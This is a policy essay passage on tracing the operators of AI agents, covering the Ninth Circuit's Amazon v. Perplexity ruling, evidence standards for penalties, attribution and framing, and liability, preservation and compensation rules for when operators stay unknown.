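A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, although stays kept it from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted them directly. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

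The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September, the court refused to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

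On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can show that those servers did contact its own, it will undermine the fact on which the ruling was based.

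#### What the case means for tracing

So far, no court in this case has held that an agent must identify itself to a website. A site can write such a duty into its terms, and contract claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn, which lost a CFAA argument against the data company hiQ but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. But a contract claim requires a defendant whom the site can find, and a hostile operator with a fake account has already broken the terms, so adding a duty to identify its agent makes little difference.

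Amazon didn't really need the label for tracing, either. It already knows whom to contact about an order, because a logged-in shopper has an account, an address and usually a card. The label would have identified the software in use, mainly so that Amazon could block it. Amazon can sometimes block software without a label, as it did in September with Meta's assistant, Muse, which it complained doesn't identify itself while browsing.

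The ruling could make other agents harder to trace. Ropes & Gray advises developers that designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to create legal problems under the CFAA. Agents built that way use their users' home connections, so websites can't tell them apart from their users by IP address.

### How much evidence a penalty needs

Whatever duties the law imposes, somebody eventually has to decide whether to act against a particular customer on evidence that may be wrong. A simple way to set the standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *B* be the harm that acting prevents if the accused is responsible, *C* the harm it does if the accused is innocent, and *p* the probability that the accused is responsible. Acting does more good than harm on average when

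p > C / (B + C)

If slowing an account down for an hour would cost an innocent customer $10 but prevent $190 of damage by a guilty one, a 5 per cent probability of guilt is enough to justify it. If suspending an account for a month would cost an innocent business $6,000 but save a guilty one's victims $4,000, the provider should want a probability of at least 60 per cent. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer makes the harm to an innocent customer (*C*) ten times the benefit of acting against a guilty one (*B*), which gives a threshold of about 91 per cent.

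| Consequence | Usual standard | Tracing evidence that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limiting | The site's or provider's own judgement | Unusual traffic, or two matches on a semantic canary |
| Suspending an account | The provider's terms | An exact match on a random code, plus a log in which the agent requests the harmful actions |
| Civil liability | More likely than not | The same, plus evidence of who was using the account |
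| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Independent evidence as well, such as a seized computer, that rules out theft and framing |
| A state's public accusation | None that binds | Several unrelated kinds of evidence, including some that outsiders can check |

In the earlier calculation for conversations, three semantic matches gave about a 93 per cent chance that a matched account was the right one. That seems high enough to meet even Blackstone's standard, but it applies only to the account. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the account holder was the one using it, the chance of having identified the right person falls to 0.93 × 0.8, or about 74 per cent.

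Courts also distrust proof that rests on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off course at night, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that odds in the woman's favour were not enough to prove that the bus was the defendant's. A list of statistical matches has the same weakness unless something in the logs connects a particular customer to the event.

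#### Degrees of confidence

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2015) argues that attribution is a matter of degree. It divides the problem into three questions: how an attack worked (tactical), what the attackers did overall (operational), and who was responsible and why (strategic). Investigators can be almost certain of the tactical answer and still be guessing at the strategic one. The quality of their answers depends on their skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was.

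American intelligence agencies grade their confidence in an attribution. Their 2018 guide to cyber attribution reserves high confidence for a judgement beyond reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. A single canary match among 300 innocent ones would not meet even the standard for low confidence.

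A false match is an accident, so further tests, such as a fresh canary or a check of the payment records, can usually expose it. A planted trail is more dangerous because somebody designed it to match the other evidence. Suppose investigators think there is a 5 per cent chance that an enemy is framing a customer. Finding the secret code in that customer's session doesn't change that estimate, since an enemy framing the customer would have put it there. Finding ten more codes that arrived the same way wouldn't change it either.

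The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows how such a trail can fail. The malware contained metadata copied from North Korean malware, a feature that analysts were known to compare, and some analysts blamed North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the forger had overlooked a mismatch between the metadata and the rest of the file. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers with this and other attacks. Investigators tracing an agent should likewise look for evidence that a forger would not have thought to copy or could not have accessed.

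A government that accuses another state needs this kind of evidence most, because a mistake can lead to sanctions or retaliation against people who had no part in the attack. A group of United Nations experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but no court makes them do so, and states often keep their best evidence secret. An AI company should be just as careful about accusing a foreign government.

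### Rules for when the operator stays unknown

Sometimes no amount of investigation will produce a name. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, offer a way to think about who else should answer for the harm. They measure a party's contribution by how much less likely the harm would have been without it:

contribution = P(harm as things happened) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

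A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution, provided that it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose the chance of harm was 90 per cent, but would have been zero without the operator and 60 per cent without the reseller who sold it access. Their contributions are the reductions in that chance, 90 and 30 percentage points. If both could have foreseen the harm, the operator bears 75 per cent of the responsibility and the reseller 25 per cent. A victim who can't find the operator then has nobody to claim 75 per cent of the loss from. Hu and colleagues assign any share that no individual party bears to the institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't. That doesn't settle how to make anyone pay.

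#### Preserving and searching records

By the time a victim gets a court order, the provider may have deleted the records. American law already requires email companies and similar services to preserve existing records for 90 days when a government agency asks, while the agency seeks a court order. The agency can extend this by another 90 days. Legislators could make clear that this duty applies to model providers, let victims apply through a regulator, and require providers to search for canaries. The provider could then stop the agent and tell the victim what it had done, even if the account holder's name is false.

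However, a preservation order can't bring back deleted text, so it is likely to lead to demands that providers keep everything for longer. That would mean storing millions of innocent people's conversations in case one of them matters. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a comparable law, which had made telephone and internet companies keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years.

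The privacy objection is convincing against keeping everyone's sessions for a long time, but much less so against freezing a few sessions around a known event. Small hosting companies can also afford to freeze sessions, but not to build a search system. It would therefore be reasonable to require a search system only from large providers, even though some hostile operators would move to small ones.

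#### Making the supplier of access pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, contains a useful precedent. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor has a month to name one or to name its own supplier. If it does neither, it becomes liable itself. A similar rule for access to AI models would make resellers either name the customer or pay for the damage, which would give them a reason to find out who their customers are before anything went wrong.

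Resellers would also have a reason to drop customers who are hard to check, such as a student, a two-person start-up or a dissident with good reasons to stay anonymous. A frightened reseller might reveal a customer's identity to anyone who alleged harm. In lawsuits against anonymous online critics, many American courts won't order a company to reveal the critic's name until the person suing has notified the critic and produced some evidence. The same procedure, with a cap on what a reseller can owe, would protect most honest customers, though some resellers would still be overcautious.

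This rule should not apply to developers who publish open-weight models. They have no customer to name and no access to withdraw, and unlimited liability for strangers' actions would probably stop everyone but the largest companies from publishing. The directive makes a related exception for free software supplied outside a business. The rule could apply to a company that rents out an open-weight model, because that company has customers. It couldn't reach operators who run models on their own hardware, and an illegal reseller abroad would ignore it. In the reseller's case, a victim might still have a claim against the provider if the provider had overlooked clear signs that its accounts were being resold.

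#### Presumptions against missing logs

If missing records always help the defendant, companies have a reason not to keep any. Hu and colleagues would judge a party by what it should reasonably have known, so that it can't gain from incomplete documentation. They refer to a presumption of fault in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence under a court order. American federal courts apply a stricter test to lost electronic records. They can presume the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

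A presumption of this kind could be disastrous for someone framed by a planted trail. A small developer who kept no logs would have to prove their innocence without them, while a hostile operator could produce a neat log written afterwards.

The rule would be safer if the party had a legal duty to keep the log, other evidence already connected the party to the event, and the presumption covered only what the log would have recorded. Someone running an agent at home would then face no presumption. Courts should give little weight to a log that its owner could have rewritten, unless the owner had deposited hashes of it with someone else at the time. Because a presumption can only apply against a defendant, the rule helps only when investigators have found someone in the chain, such as a reseller.

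#### Insurance and compensation funds

A fund can pay the victim even if nobody identifies the operator. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate people injured by untraced drivers. The Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to use similar schemes, preferably without public money, when no liable company can be found. If untraced agents caused $50 million of eligible losses in a year when providers sold $50 billion of model access, a 0.1 per cent levy on those sales would cover the losses.

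Such a fund would not deter the operator, and customers of hosted models would pay for harm done by people running models at home. Insured drivers accept a similar unfairness, but fraud is a more serious problem. A hit-and-run usually leaves an injured person, whereas a company could blame an unknown AI agent for almost any intrusion, including one by its own staff. EU motor insurance rules address a similar risk by letting countries restrict claims for property damage when the vehicle is unidentified.

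A fund to compensate for harm by agents could start by covering individuals' losses, require a prompt police report, and have claimants bear the first part of each loss. It might work better if it covered harm from any untraced intrusion, because proving that an agent was involved can be as hard as finding its operator. Small developers could be exempt from the levy without much effect on the fund's income.

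#### Refusing unidentified agents

A website can also protect itself in advance by refusing agents that don't identify their operators. This requires no investigation and gives honest operators a reason to identify themselves. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon's terms of service intact, so American sites can write the refusal into their user contracts as well as build it into their software.

Large shops could use the same right to keep out competitors' assistants and steer customers towards their own. The appeals court thought an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*), also took Perplexity's side. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, filed a brief for Amazon. Requiring identification would also hurt people with good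 reason to stay anonymous.

As with lists of approved signers, these objections are strongest for ordinary public pages. A site could leave those pages open and ask for identification, or a pseudonym that a court can link to a real identity, only when an agent tries to spend money, create accounts or send messages in bulk. An agent that passes for a human visitor will avoid this check, so the site still has to limit what any unverified visitor can do.
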